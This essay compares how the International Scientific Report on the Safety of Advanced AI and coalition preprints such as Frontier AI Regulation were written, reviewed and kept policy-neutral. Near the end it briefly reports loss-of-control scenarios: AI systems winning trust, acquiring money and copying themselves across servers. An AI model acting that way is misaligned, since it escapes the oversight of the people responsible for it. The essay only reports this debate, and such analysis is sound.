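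The 2026 edition expanded the group of reviewers again, with 18 from industry and 30 from civil society. OpenAI was now among the companies, but Zhipu was no longer listed, which left no Chinese developer. Neither edition included any of the big AI developers in the writing group, and the writers decided which comments to accept. After May 2024, however, companies gained the chance to point out errors and omissions before publication.

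### Laboratory staff as authors

The coalitions had let company staff be authors, not just commenters. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* had 21 authors, 13 of whom worked for AI laboratories: ten for Google DeepMind, two for OpenAI and one, Jack Clark, for Anthropic. *Frontier AI Regulation* had a smaller share, with seven of its 24 authors working mainly for AI companies or their research arms: three at OpenAI, two at Google DeepMind, one at Microsoft and one at Cohere For AI.

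The second count depends on definitions. A stricter count would be six, excluding Cohere For AI, which the UK government's list of summit attendees put under academia and civil society, while putting its parent company, Cohere, under industry. A broader count would be nine, adding Gillian Hadfield, who listed OpenAI as the last of four affiliations, and Yonadav Shavit, who did his share of the work while a contractor for OpenAI.

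The interim report's rule would have prevented one of these papers and severely weakened the other. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* would have lost 13 authors, including Shevlane, who led it. *Frontier AI Regulation* would have lost three of the six people who steered the work, and perhaps also two lawyers from Akin Gump, who were private sector representatives in the ordinary sense. Under the 50% test that the interim report used for its asterisk, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* would also count as company research, but *Frontier AI Regulation* would not, because its share of company authors is well below 50%.

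Shevlane and colleagues supply the best argument for including laboratory staff. They write that nothing can replace a developer's own evaluations, because its researchers know how a model was designed and have deeper access to it than outsiders do. Laboratory staff had a similar advantage in writing about evaluation in 2023, because they knew which tests were practical and when in a training run someone could act on the results. A joint paper by employees of three competing laboratories also showed that people close to the work thought such tests feasible, which an outside proposal could not have shown. Its title page showed the connection, so readers could discount the argument if they wished.

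Discounting for a conflict of interest is difficult, however, because the conflict can affect which questions a paper addresses as well as how it answers them. Shevlane and colleagues set aside "structural" risks, which depend on how AI interacts with wider social, political and economic forces, for the good reason that testing a model reveals little about them. The choice also suited large developers, whose market power is one of those risks. Authors with no ties to the industry might have made the same choice. Readers cannot tell from the text alone whether employment had any effect, a question that does not arise when a rule excludes authors with such ties.

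The better practice depends on the document's purpose. Laboratory authorship suits a technical proposal that others can test and reject, provided the affiliations are visible. It is harder to defend in a proposal for regulating the laboratories, even one that asks for strict rules, because large companies may find licences easier to obtain than new competitors do. Bengio was right to keep developers out of drafting a report that 30 governments had agreed to support as a common body of evidence. He was also right to let them comment on later editions, which recovered some of the knowledge lost by excluding them without giving them control of the text.

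The 2025 and 2026 editions list company reviewers only by organisation, which makes the process less open. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* names Clark of Anthropic as an author, but the 2025 reviewer list does not show who at Anthropic read the draft or what changes that person requested.

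## Review: who could change the text

A list of reviewers shows who read a draft, but not what happened when they objected, which depends on which of three powers they had. Reviewers who can only comment may point out errors and ask for changes, but the writers can ignore them. Reviewers who can force a change can insist on different wording even if the writers disagree. Reviewers who can block publication can stop the whole text from appearing, which usually gives them influence over the wording too, since most writers would rather give up a sentence than lose the report.

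The interim report's Expert Advisory Panel could comment on the whole text but could not force a change or block publication. Unlike most reviewers, its members also had the right to have their remaining objections printed in the report.

### How the panel's comments reached the text

The panel first advised on the report's scope. Advice at this stage can achieve more than later comments on wording, because writers lose little by dropping a chapter they have not started. Under the UK government's rules, the panel was then to hold at least two meetings, chaired by Bengio, and give feedback on drafts. Bengio confirms in his foreword to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the panel's members commented on the full draft.

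Officials in the Secretariat collated the comments and coordinated the edits that followed. With 32 readers, someone has to do this job, and it requires judgement. Merging five similar complaints into one, for example, saves the writers time but may hide how many people complained. There is no sign that the Secretariat misused this role, but outsiders cannot easily check because the rules did not require anyone to publish the comments or the writers' replies.

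Bengio and the Secretariat then had to seek consensus among the panel's members on the report's content. The rules required the writers to describe disagreements among experts objectively, so panel members who disagreed about whether people might lose control of AI only had to agree that the report described the dispute fairly. If the meetings did not produce agreement, Bengio decided the matter himself. The rules did not provide for a vote, and the panel could not remove a sentence he wanted to keep, even if its members were unanimous.

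Finally, the panel received a near-final version. Members who still disagreed could have their views noted in footnotes or an appendix. The UK government did not specify how much time members would get to read this version, how long a note could be or who would word it, and it did not require the Chair to reply.

Only members of the panel, including any ministry officials among them, could object in print. The senior advisers and writers could not, although Bengio had chosen them for their expertise. If Arvind Narayanan, for example, had thought a passage exaggerated what AI could do, he would have had to persuade Bengio, accept the passage or withdraw.

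No panel member could block publication. The UK government could probably have blocked it in practice, because its science department published the report, but the rules gave it no veto over the content. A country can withhold its nominee, but the 2026 edition appeared without one from the United States.

Bengio and colleagues describe the panel's role in the 2026 edition as "technical feedback only". Bengio's 2024 description was broader and credited the panel with shaping the scope. The newer wording protects the writers from the suspicion that governments approved the text, and it protects the governments from appearing to have endorsed it. The panel never had more than an advisory role, so the change in wording does not show that it lost any power.

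### Ireland's two objections

Only one member, Ciarán Seoighe, had differing views printed in the interim report. He was deputy director general of Science Foundation Ireland, a public research funder. His two entries appear under the heading "Differing views", between Bengio's closing note and the glossary.

In the first entry he objected that the general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the report described the future of AI as not predetermined, but he thought its language could leave the impression that the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

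Part of this problem came from the report's remit, which excluded the laws and policies that might help. The writers described dangers at length and benefits only briefly, and they found no technical safeguard that gave strong assurance against harm. A reader who sees serious problems and weak technical remedies, but no political ones, may well conclude that little can be done, and milder adjectives would not have changed that. The writers tried to prevent this conclusion by stressing, at the end of the executive summary, that much depends on the choices of societies and governments.

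In his second entry, he asked that future editions assess the effects of generative AI on the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, and cover the range of regulatory approaches that could reduce the risks to society. He also asked for an account of human rights assessments, in which people examine how a system might affect others' rights before anyone builds or deploys it. He called their absence a significant omission.

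The request about regulation may reflect what Seoighe expected of the project. Before the report was published, he told the Business Post, an Irish newspaper, that it would offer policymakers "broad" guidance on future regulation (*UK-led AI risk report will avoid ‘late scramble’ on safety*). The writers could not recommend any regulation, although they might have described the options without choosing between them. The request about rights was easier to meet, because the report already covered other ways of assessing AI systems.

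Both entries read like meeting minutes, with phrases such as "Noted concern that" and "Requested that". Somebody seems to have summarised Seoighe's objections instead of printing them in his own words. Bengio did not add a reply, so readers cannot tell whether he disagreed about the tone or ran out of time to change it.

The objection about rights had some effect. Seoighe, interviewed for Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), said that Ireland had raised it on earlier drafts and that "the team in the UK" had addressed it in later versions. Since the complaint still appeared in the interim report, the writers presumably made the changes for the January 2025 edition. His remark also suggests that panel members took their requests for changes mainly to the Secretariat.

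Seoighe described himself as a conduit for Irish researchers, including Barry O'Sullivan of University College Cork, Susan Leavy of University College Dublin and Alan Smeaton of Dublin City University, so the views printed under his name may have come from several specialists. Leavy, an AI ethicist, later joined the project. Seoighe said she was in the core writing group, while the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* lists her as a senior adviser. Her appointment may have been unrelated to the printed objections, but it gave one of the researchers he had consulted a more direct route to the writers.

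However, a panel member who persuades the Chair to add a subject to one edition cannot stop him from leaving related subjects out of the next. After what Bengio describes as extensive consultation, he and his colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias and privacy, two subjects closely connected with individual rights, and left them to other assessments.

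### One dissenter among 32

The other 31 members may have printed no objections because they agreed with the text. They had already commented on the full draft, and the writers often presented both sides of a dispute, which would have removed many reasons to object. But they probably did not agree on every point, since the contributors state in the executive summary that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". According to the disclaimer, the report does not represent the views of any particular individual in the advisory groups, so a member who disliked a passage could let it stand without appearing to endorse it.

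Members may also have been short of time, since the interim report came out 15 weeks after the UK announced who was on the panel. Unless they had started earlier, they had to fit all their work on the scope, the full draft and the near-final version into that period. In his closing note, Bengio concedes that the short timetable forced "several difficult procedural decisions" and left many important issues unaddressed or only briefly covered. A panel member with a full-time ministry job might have had to choose between reading the last draft closely and writing a careful objection to it.

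A third possible explanation is that members were reluctant to disagree in public. About half the panel worked for governments or international bodies. Seoighe's entries give his country in brackets after his name, so an objection from a government official could easily have looked like a diplomatic protest. Some officials would probably have needed permission to object. The July 2025 notice on the panel for the *International AI Safety Report* also asked members to promote the report at home, which would be awkward for a member who was objecting to it in an appendix. It is not clear that members already had this task in May 2024.

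Seoighe praised the project before publication, criticised the text in print, and remained on the panel for the next edition. His experience suggests that dissent carried little risk, at least for someone from a research funder in a small country. An official from the United States or China might have judged the risk differently.

The Secretariat's records could help decide between these explanations, because its officials collated the comments. The most useful records would show when members received the near-final draft, how long they had to respond, and how many comments the writers accepted or rejected. If members had commented extensively and the writers had accepted most of the changes, silence would probably mean agreement. A short deadline and few comments would suggest lack of time. If the writers had rejected many serious comments and the members had still declined to print them,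 reluctance would be the most likely reason, and interviews with former members could test that. Without such evidence, readers can conclude only that nobody else objected strongly enough to go on record.

Neither the January 2025 edition nor the 2026 edition lists a "Differing views" section in its table of contents, so readers of these later editions have no single place to look for dissent. Some panel members may still have disagreed, and the rules also allowed objections to appear in footnotes.

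In July 2025 the rules on the UK's web page for the *International AI Safety Report* still allowed the report to note dissenting views. The government had originally intended to review and update the rules before any report after the first, but the only change listed on the page by that July was a new list of panel members. The published dispute procedure expressly covered the interim report and its January 2025 successor, so it is unclear how far it bound Bengio when he prepared the 2026 edition.

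### Sources that no journal had reviewed

The panel's comments mattered more because some of the report's sources had not been peer reviewed. The UK government had accepted this in advance, on condition that the writers cited only high-quality work. Most of the writers' criteria for quality concern how a piece argues and how openly it describes its methods. The weakest criterion is influence on other scientists, because a mistaken paper can attract a lot of attention and a good paper from the previous month has had little time to attract any. The writers presented the criteria as examples rather than a complete test and did not publish a rating for each source, so readers cannot tell how strictly they applied them.

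Some references clearly fall short of these criteria, including the user documentation for Midjourney, an image generator, and Meta's web page presenting its Llama 3 model. The writers cited both as examples of existing AI models. A company's own page is good enough evidence that its product exists, though it would be poor evidence that the product was safe.

Asterisks in the reference list mark sources with company authorship, not sources that lack peer review. The first reference, an arXiv preprint on AI-powered autonomous weapons, has no asterisk. To find out whether a source was peer reviewed, readers must check whether it appeared in a journal or conference proceedings.

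Bengio wrote in his closing note that he expected the next edition to be more explicit, in some cases, about how compelling particular research was, given its methods. This would help readers more than general criteria, because a well-known paper may strongly support one claim but barely support another.

### The IPCC, journals and coalitions

The panel lacks power over the text, whereas governments have much more control over IPCC reports. At journals, an editor makes the final decision, while coalitions decide for themselves what their preprints say.

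| Process | Who can comment | Who can force a change | Who can block publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | Panel members, senior advisers and invited specialists | No reviewer; the Chair decides | No reviewer; the UK government controlled publication in practice |
| IPCC report | Outside experts and governments | Governments, mainly in the summary | Governments, by refusing approval or acceptance |
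| Anonymous journal review | Referees whom the editor chooses | The editor, as a condition of acceptance | The editor, but only in that journal |
| Coalition preprint | People whom the organisers invite | Nobody outside the group | Nobody outside the group, unless the archive rejects the paper |

The IPCC was a model for both the UK government's rules and the report's structure, but it reviews drafts more slowly and more openly. Under an older version of the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication*, experts review a draft first, then experts and governments review it together, and then governments review the summary. The first stage normally lasts eight weeks, and never less than six. Eight weeks is more than half the time between the announcement of Bengio's panel and the publication of the interim report.

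The IPCC also publishes its reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, so anyone can find out whether a reviewer raised an objection and why the authors rejected it. Readers of Seoighe's two entries cannot check either. Publishing the panel's comments would not have required another round of review. Some officials might have commented less frankly if they expected publication, and removing names would not always have hidden a country's position. Even so, publishing a summary of the main objections, with the writers' replies, would have exposed members to little extra risk.

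The IPCC (2024) also appoints Review Editors, who do not help draft the report. They cannot review chapters they wrote, and they must report on the review in writing. The Lead Authors remain responsible for the final text, much as Bengio was for his, but the Review Editors must ensure that an annex describes any significant scientific differences that remain. For the interim report, by contrast, Bengio led the drafting, chaired the panel's meetings and ruled on its objections. A difference reached the appendix only if a panel member accepted the offer to have it noted. An independent editor could have checked how Bengio handled criticism without taking away his final say.

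Governments have the most control over an IPCC report's summary for policymakers, which their delegates approve line by line. According to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), governments accept the underlying chapters without discussing each line, recognising them as a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject. Any later changes of substance to the chapters must be necessary for consistency with the approved summary, so governments can affect the chapters indirectly but cannot simply rewrite them.

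Line-by-line approval lets governments weaken a report. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes how delegates from 195 countries spent a week arguing over the summary of the IPCC's latest synthesis report. Drawing on an account by the only media outlet allowed to observe the talks, it reports that large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, succeeded in weakening the summary's message. However, governments find it harder to disown a text their own delegates have approved. The interim report's writers avoided such bargaining, but the governments that supported their work did not have to accept any of its text.

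Other arrangements lie between these two. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested an advisory council that could add dissenting footnotes to an annual report, which was all Bengio's panel could do, and could also change the wording by a two-thirds vote. The council would approve the report by consensus if possible, and otherwise by the same majority. No single country could then have blocked publication or imposed a change, but a large group of countries could have overruled the scientists.

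Journal review protects critics differently, by letting referees stay anonymous. They can tell a famous author that a paper is wrong without risking a public quarrel, whereas a panel member's printed objection carries a name and a country. Referees normally only advise, but an editor can require changes before accepting a paper. Authors can refuse and try another journal, so one editor's rejection rarely keeps a paper out of print for good. Two or three referees could hardly have covered everything in the interim report, from biology to copyright law, and few journals could have promised a decision in time for the Seoul summit.

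The coalitions relied on workshops and comments from invited readers, who can be as expert and as severe as journal referees. But the organisers chose these readers, no independent editor checked how the coalitions responded to the comments, and readers who still disagreed had no right to have their objections printed. Co-authors had more leverage, because a well-known one could embarrass the group by withdrawing their name.

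The 2026 edition of the commissioned report combined this informal method with its official procedure. Outside specialists read early drafts. The panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society then received a consolidated version. Bengio and his colleagues thank 71 informal reviewers by name, including Miles Brundage, Markus Anderljung, Anton Korinek and Jess Whittlestone, who had all helped lead coalition preprints. The writers incorporated feedback "where appropriate", so these reviewers, like the governments' nominees, could only advise.

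## Policy neutrality: what the report may not say

Yoshua Bengio, as Chair, had the final say on the wording of the interim report, but he had to follow paragraph 11 of the UK government's principles and procedures, which states: "Reports will be neutral on policy issues and will not make policy recommendations." All five coalition preprints made recommendations, so this rule explains the clearest difference in content between the two kinds of report.

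### What "neutral" could mean

The government did not define neutrality. The rule at least bans recommendations, such as telling governments to license AI developers or spend more on safety research. Readers can easily check this by looking for sentences that tell somebody to do something.

The rule could also ban implied recommendations. Writers can steer readers towards a policy without recommending it, for instance by describing a danger at length and mentioning only one remedy. Implied recommendations are harder to check for, because readers with different politics will notice different hints.

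Under the strictest interpretation, the rule bans any value judgement about what is good, important or acceptable. The writers could then state that a model helps amateurs with a dangerous experiment, but not that this is a serious problem.

Paragraph 11 bans recommendations. The words "neutral on policy issues" would be redundant if they ruled out only explicit recommendations, so the government presumably wanted to discourage implied ones too. It cannot have wanted a text free of value judgements, because it commissioned a report on safety, and calling a system unsafe involves judging that the harm matters.

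The IPCC, on which Bengio modelled the project, has a similar rule but applies it to a wider subject. The IPCC (2010) describes its information, which includes options for limiting climate change and adapting to it, as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Under its principles, IPCC reports should be neutral on policy but may deal objectively with factors that bear on particular policies. Its authors can therefore compare a carbon tax with a subsidy, provided they don't tell governments which to adopt. *Policy directed by science*, an article from Brazil's national climate panel (PBMC), explains that the IPCC's specialists in limiting emissions like to compare themselves to mapmakers who draw the map and leave governments to choose the route.

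The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* evaluated technical ways to reduce risk but excluded political, legal and social measures. Paragraph 11 did not require this exclusion, since a neutral survey of licensing schemes, with the evidence for and against each, would have made no recommendation. The stated objectives did not require it either. They mention only capabilities and risks, and Bengio's group had already gone beyond them by including technical remedies.

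### The argument for the rule

The UK government gave no reasons for paragraph 11 in the rulebook, but a good argument for it needs only three premises:

- Governments that disagree about policy can still share evidence.
- Writers can state evidence without implying a policy.
- Recommendations would cost the report more trust than they would add in usefulness.

If all three are true, a neutral report gives every government something it can use and sacrifices little.

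### Whether governments can share evidence

The Expert Advisory Panel's membership supports the claim that governments can share evidence. China, the United States and the EU regulate AI very differently, yet each nominated a member. The IPCC has likewise kept oil exporters and low-lying island states in one process for decades.

Supporting a neutral report, however, commits a government to nothing, so participation does not prove that a government accepts the findings. IPCC delegates also argue hard over sentences about evidence when they can see which policies those sentences would favour. Neutrality removes one obstacle to sharing evidence, but it was not enough to keep every country on the panel. The 2026 edition also contains no specific policy recommendations, according to *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview in Transformer, an online publication about AI. Yet the United States, whatever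 the reason, no longer had a nominee on the panel.

### Whether evidence can stand apart from policy

Facts alone don't determine policy. According to the report, adversaries can usually get around an AI system's safeguards with low to moderate effort. Governments that agree on this finding could still respond differently. One that greatly fears misuse might restrict the release of powerful models, another might accept the danger for the sake of the benefits, and a third might pay for research into better safeguards.

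A factual finding comes closer to a policy recommendation when almost everyone shares the relevant values. Strong evidence that a chatbot enabled amateurs to start an epidemic would amount to a call for action, however drily the writers put it. But the pressure to act would come from a near-universal wish to avoid epidemics, so stating the fact would not make the writers partisan.

A more difficult objection comes from the philosopher of science Richard Rudner, who argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis. Scientists therefore have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. He argued that people should demand much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance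 of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

Two scientists can agree on the probability that a danger is real and still disagree about whether to warn, because they may judge the harms of a missed danger and a false alarm differently. Let *p* be that probability, *M* the harm from failing to warn about a real danger, and *F* the harm from a false alarm. A warning does less expected harm than silence when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the writers should warn only when the probability exceeds 50%. If missing a real danger is 99 times worse than a false alarm, they should warn whenever it exceeds 1%.

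The interim report found "no strong evidence" that current systems helped people to make biological weapons. That finding required a judgement about what counts as strong evidence. The report mentioned the shortage of studies afterwards, but scientists who worried more about missing a danger could have begun with it.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let whoever has to act decide how bad each mistake would be. This would suit paragraph 11, since scientists would supply the probabilities and governments would make the value judgments. But Bengio's writers often had no reliable probabilities to report. They noted, for example, that researchers had not agreed on a method for assessing the likelihood of loss of control. Rudner had also anticipated Jeffrey's reply, and pointed out that a scientist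 who states a probability has accepted a hypothesis about what the probability is.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended the argument to choices that scientists make before they reach a conclusion. Her main example was research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours reduces the risk of missing a danger but increases the risk of a false alarm. People who test AI models face a similar choice when they decide how hard to try to bring out a dangerous ability before concluding that a model lacks it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* warns that first estimates of a model's abilities may be too low, because researchers sometimes find ways to elicit better performance only after its release.

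Another way to keep values out, which Gregor Betz defended in 2013, is to hedge a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it. Bengio's writers often did this. A sentence such as "some experts consider loss of control likely and others consider it implausible" is true whoever turns out to be right, but it leaves out how many experts hold each view and how good their reasons are, which a policymaker would want to know. Elsewhere the writers were more willing to weigh opinion, describing scenarios in which AI dramatically reduces demand for labour as "relatively fringe" among economists.

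Rudner and Douglas give good reasons to think that scientists cannot avoid value judgements entirely, but they do not show that neutrality on policy is pointless. In Douglas's view, values may help scientists decide how much evidence to demand, but must not take the place of evidence. For example, a writer who dislikes regulation may ask for stronger evidence of a danger, but may not treat that dislike as a reason to think the danger isn't real. Bengio's group could meet that standard, and it is strict enough for the argument for paragraph 11, which requires only that governments with different policies can recognise the account of the evidence as fair.

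### Whether recommendations would cost too much trust

The evidence on whether governments trust a report more when it makes no recommendations is indirect, because nobody has published the same report with and without them. By 2024 governments had plenty of advice on AI, including that in the five coalition preprints, but no account of the evidence written with advice from nominees of both China and the United States. If Bengio's group had called for licences, any government that opposed licensing would have had an excuse to dismiss the chapters on capabilities and risks as well. The writers also had no special authority to recommend laws. Their knowledge of how AI models work did not qualify them to decide how much economic growth a country should give up for safety, and no electorate had chosen them to do so.

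The drawback of leaving policy out is that readers have to work out for themselves what to do. A large government can assign its own analysts to this, but a small one may depend on outside advice.

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke offers a way out of this dilemma by distinguishing four roles for scientists who deal with politics. A pure scientist publishes results and takes no interest in their use. A science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers, while an issue advocate argues for a particular course of action. An honest broker sets out the range of possible policies so that decision-makers can choose according to their own values.

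In Pielke's terms, the coalition preprints were openly issue advocacy. IPCC scientists who map policy options aim to be honest brokers. Bengio's report came closest to science arbitration, because it explained the risks without setting out the political options. Pielke thinks the arbiter's role suits problems on which people share a goal and the facts are fairly certain, as when a tornado is approaching a town. When values conflict and uncertainty is great, he thinks scientists should choose between advocacy and honest brokering. Bengio's report described general-purpose AI as a problem of this second kind. By Pielke's criteria, it was right to avoid recommendations but should have described the options.

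There were reasonable excuses for leaving a survey of policy options out of the first edition in May 2024. The writers had only a few months, and few laws on general-purpose AI had been in force long enough to study their effects, so the survey would have consisted largely of proposals and predictions. Choosing which proposals to include would also have caused disputes, since a list that omitted a ban on the most powerful models, or began with one, would have looked partisan to some readers. These excuses become weaker as countries gain experience with AI laws, and a later edition could reasonably include the survey.

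The rule restricts the report, not the people who write it. A revised version of *Managing AI Risks*, recommendations included, appeared in *Science* in the same month as the interim report. Speaking as a researcher, not as Chair, Bengio told Transformer that an international agreement on AI was in the rational interest of various countries. This arrangement lets governments use the report without endorsing its Chair's politics, but it also gives sceptics a reason to wonder whether his known views influenced the selection of evidence. Bengio did not always keep the roles far apart. In the same interview, he remarked that slow progress in managing risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

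The claim about trust plausibly justifies leaving out recommendations. It is a much weaker reason to leave out descriptions of policy, since the IPCC describes policy options and still has the support of governments.

### How neutral the text is

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* states in its introduction that it does not comment on which policies would be appropriate. It adds that policymakers must decide how to balance opportunities against risks and how cautious to be about risks that remain ambiguous.

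The conclusion does not fully keep to this division. The writers argue there that AI will probably have profound effects and may keep advancing quickly. In their view, "the precautionary principle implies an urgent need to broker consensus", and the risks call for resources to study and reduce them. The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that people should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against a serious threat. Governments disagree about it. EU treaty law applies it to environmental policy, for example, while American officials have often been more sceptical. By relying on it, the writers answered a question about caution that they had left to policymakers in the introduction.

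The sentence is a recommendation, though a very general one. It does not favour any law, agency or budget, and the call for consensus added little, because the countries at Bletchley Park had already promised to build a shared understanding of AI risks. But the writers also called for resources, and a government that thought safety research already had enough money could fairly object that they had told it to spend more.

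The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* takes a more specific position in a less conspicuous passage about how regulation lags behind technology. It states that policymakers "face the challenge of creating a flexible regulatory environment" that keeps the pace of AI development and deployment manageable for public safety. This assumes that governments should regulate AI and that they should manage the pace of its development, and opponents of AI regulation reject both assumptions.

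The report's scope also affects its neutrality. Because the writers concentrated on risks, policymakers who want to weigh them against benefits find detailed evidence on only one side. Ireland's complaint that the tone was too negative is partly about this imbalance. A report on a medicine's side effects can be fair without covering its benefits, provided that readers know what it omits and can find the rest elsewhere. The writers stated the omission clearly, but readers in 2024 had no equally authoritative account of AI's benefits.

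Bengio and colleagues made another such choice when they narrowed the 2026 edition to emerging risks, because rigorous analysis is, in their view, especially valuable where uncertainty is high. That reason is sensible, but it is also a judgement about which dangers most deserve attention.

Omitting regulation may have unintentionally led readers to infer from the weakness of the technical remedies that governments need to regulate. But the writers, who called political, legal and social measures "equally important", did not examine whether those measures work any better than the technical ones.

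Paragraph 11 did not stop politicians from promoting policy in the forewords. The heading above the contribution by South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, includes the phrase "Call to Action", and Michelle Donelan called for "proactive efforts" to ensure that companies develop and deploy AI safely. Neither minister proposed a particular law.

### The same people under two rules

*Managing AI Risks* is a useful comparison because six of its 24 authors also contributed to the interim report. Bengio chaired the report, Sören Mindermann coordinated the scientific work, and Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were senior advisers. None of the six belonged to the writing group.

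Policy neutrality was not the only difference between the two documents. The interim report had different drafters, a much larger group of advisers and far more space. Its senior advisers included people, such as Arvind Narayanan, who would probably not have signed the earlier paper. Paragraph 8 of the rulebook also required the writers to give an objective account of disagreements among experts. Paragraph 11 can explain why a recommendation disappeared, but paragraph 8 and the wider range of contributors better explain why a factual claim became more cautious.

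Some material stayed almost the same. Both texts open their accounts of recent progress with GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that could not reliably count to ten. Both also state that researchers do not know how to train AI systems to follow complex human values.

The treatment of loss of control changed a great deal. In *Managing AI Risks*, Bengio and colleagues gave their own warning that, without sufficient caution, "we may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems". They thought this could cause large-scale loss of life and even human extinction. They described ways control might be lost, such as AI systems gaining people's trust, acquiring money and copying themselves across servers.

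The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* also discusses catastrophic harm, but it attributes the scenarios to "some researchers" and calls them hypothetical. It reports that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others consider it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. Its section on loss of control mentions extinction only when quoting a public statement by several hundred AI researchers, and it notes that the statement did not explicitly mention loss of control.

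The two groups drew different lessons from the same analogy. Bengio and his co-authors cited computer worms, which spread and avoid detection, to show that controlling software is an old and unsolved problem. The interim report noted that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without making the internet collapse, so an irreversible loss of control need not be catastrophic. Both points are correct, but the first makes the danger seem more familiar and the second makes it seem less extreme.

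The interim report also examines the evidence more critically. The preprint cites mathematical work on power-seeking when describing how AI systems might pursue undesirable goals. The interim report explains that most such work assumes an AI system with a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers can substantially influence which goals a system acquires. This is better science than the short preprint had room for, but the ban on recommendations did not produce it.

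The effect of paragraph 11 is easier to see on spending. Bengio and colleagues wanted at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, an amount they described as comparable to funding for AI capabilities. Seven months later, the interim report gave no figure. It listed the amount that societies invest in reducing risks among the choices that remain open, and its conclusion called for "resources" without specifying how much or from whom. It did keep part of the reasoning behind the demand, that developers competing for customers may have little incentive to invest in safety.

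The proposals for government and company action underwent several kinds of change.

| Subject | *Managing AI Risks* | Interim report |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Regulators should require registration of frontier systems, incident reports and monitoring of supercomputer use | It is very difficult to track how people train, deploy and use AI models |
| Burden of proof | Companies should have to show that their plans keep risks acceptable | In aviation and medical devices, developers must make such a case to a regulator; the method has strengths and gaps |
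| Company commitments | Companies should promptly commit to specific safety measures if their systems reach dangerous capabilities | Some developers have set such thresholds voluntarily; whether these keep risk acceptable needs more research |
| Legal liability | Developers and owners should answer for harms they could foresee and prevent | It is often unclear how existing law applies, and tracing harm to a responsible person is hard |
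| Licences and halts | Governments must be ready to license exceptionally capable systems and halt their development | Outside the report's scope |

On oversight and liability, the report keeps the problem but drops the proposed solution. On the burden of proof and company commitments, it replaces the demands with descriptions of existing practice and adds information about that practice's limits. A policymaker may learn more from these two entries than from the original demands, which came with little discussion of whether they would work. Only the proposals for licences and halts have no counterpart in the report, and governments would have found those the most contentious.

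### The proposals of *Frontier AI Regulation*

*Frontier AI Regulation* is the most detailed of the coalition's policy proposals compared here. None of its 24 authors contributed to the interim report, though they thanked Rishi Bommasani of Stanford for feedback, and he later joined Bengio's writing group.

Anderljung and colleagues considered giving a supervisory authority the power to identify and punish developers who broke safety standards. They also considered requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model, and possibly to develop one. Their initial standards would have required developers to:

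- assess the risks of each model, including its dangerous capabilities and how well people can control it;
- let outside experts examine it;
- decide whether and how to release it under a standard procedure based on the assessed risk;
- keep monitoring it after release and respond to new information.

They suggested stricter requirements for future models, such as avoiding large jumps in capability between generations. They admitted such rules were hard to design, since governments could stifle innovation by overregulating or fall behind the technology by acting too slowly.

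The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* does not propose any of this scheme, but it contains much of the case for it. It notes that general-purpose AI lacks the broadly accepted standards that safety governance in other industries relies on, that outsiders struggle to track what developers do, and that enforcement can lag behind the market. These three gaps correspond closely to the three building blocks in *Frontier AI Regulation*: standards, visibility for regulators and a means of securing compliance. A reader of both could easily take the commissioned report as a description of the problem and the preprint as the solution. Others could accept that description and prefer a different solution, such as stronger liability law or public funding for outside auditors.

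The two documents differ most in how openly they state their judgements about caution. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that it would be "prudent" for regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models could be dangerous enough to need regulation, although they did not think existing models were. They openly made a judgement about inductive risk, treating a missed danger as worse than a false alarm, and told regulators how to act on it. Readers who weigh the two mistakes differently can see where they disagree. In the interim report, the same kind of judgement is harder to find because it is in phrases such as "no strong evidence" and in one sentence about precaution near the end.

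## Authority: what each kind of report claims for itself

Few readers of a report on AI risk can check the evidence behind it. A minister who reads that there is "no strong evidence" of a danger has to decide whether to trust the people who looked. Authority here means a reason to accept a finding without repeating the work. It does not include the power to make anybody act on the finding, which neither kind of report has.

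Writers can claim authority on four grounds:

- expertise: they know the subject better than most of their readers;
- representation: the countries that will use the findings had a part in choosing the contributors;
- fair procedure: they worked under rules that limit bias and give critics a hearing;
- record: their earlier statements turned out to be right.

Expertise and a good record are reasons to believe a finding, while representation is mainly a reason for governments to treat it as common ground. A fair procedure helps with both, since writers who have to answer critics tend to correct mistakes and are harder to accuse of bias. Andrew Yao, one of the senior advisers, called the interim report "authoritative" in the UK government's press release of May 2024, but did not say which of these grounds he meant.

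### What each group relied on

The coalitions relied mostly on expertise. *Managing AI Risks*, by Bengio and colleagues, listed 24 authors with their universities and institutes. Four were scholars at Chinese universities, and others were in Canada, the United States, the UK, Germany and Israel. This spread made it harder to dismiss the paper as one country's view, but no country had chosen any of the 24 to speak for it.

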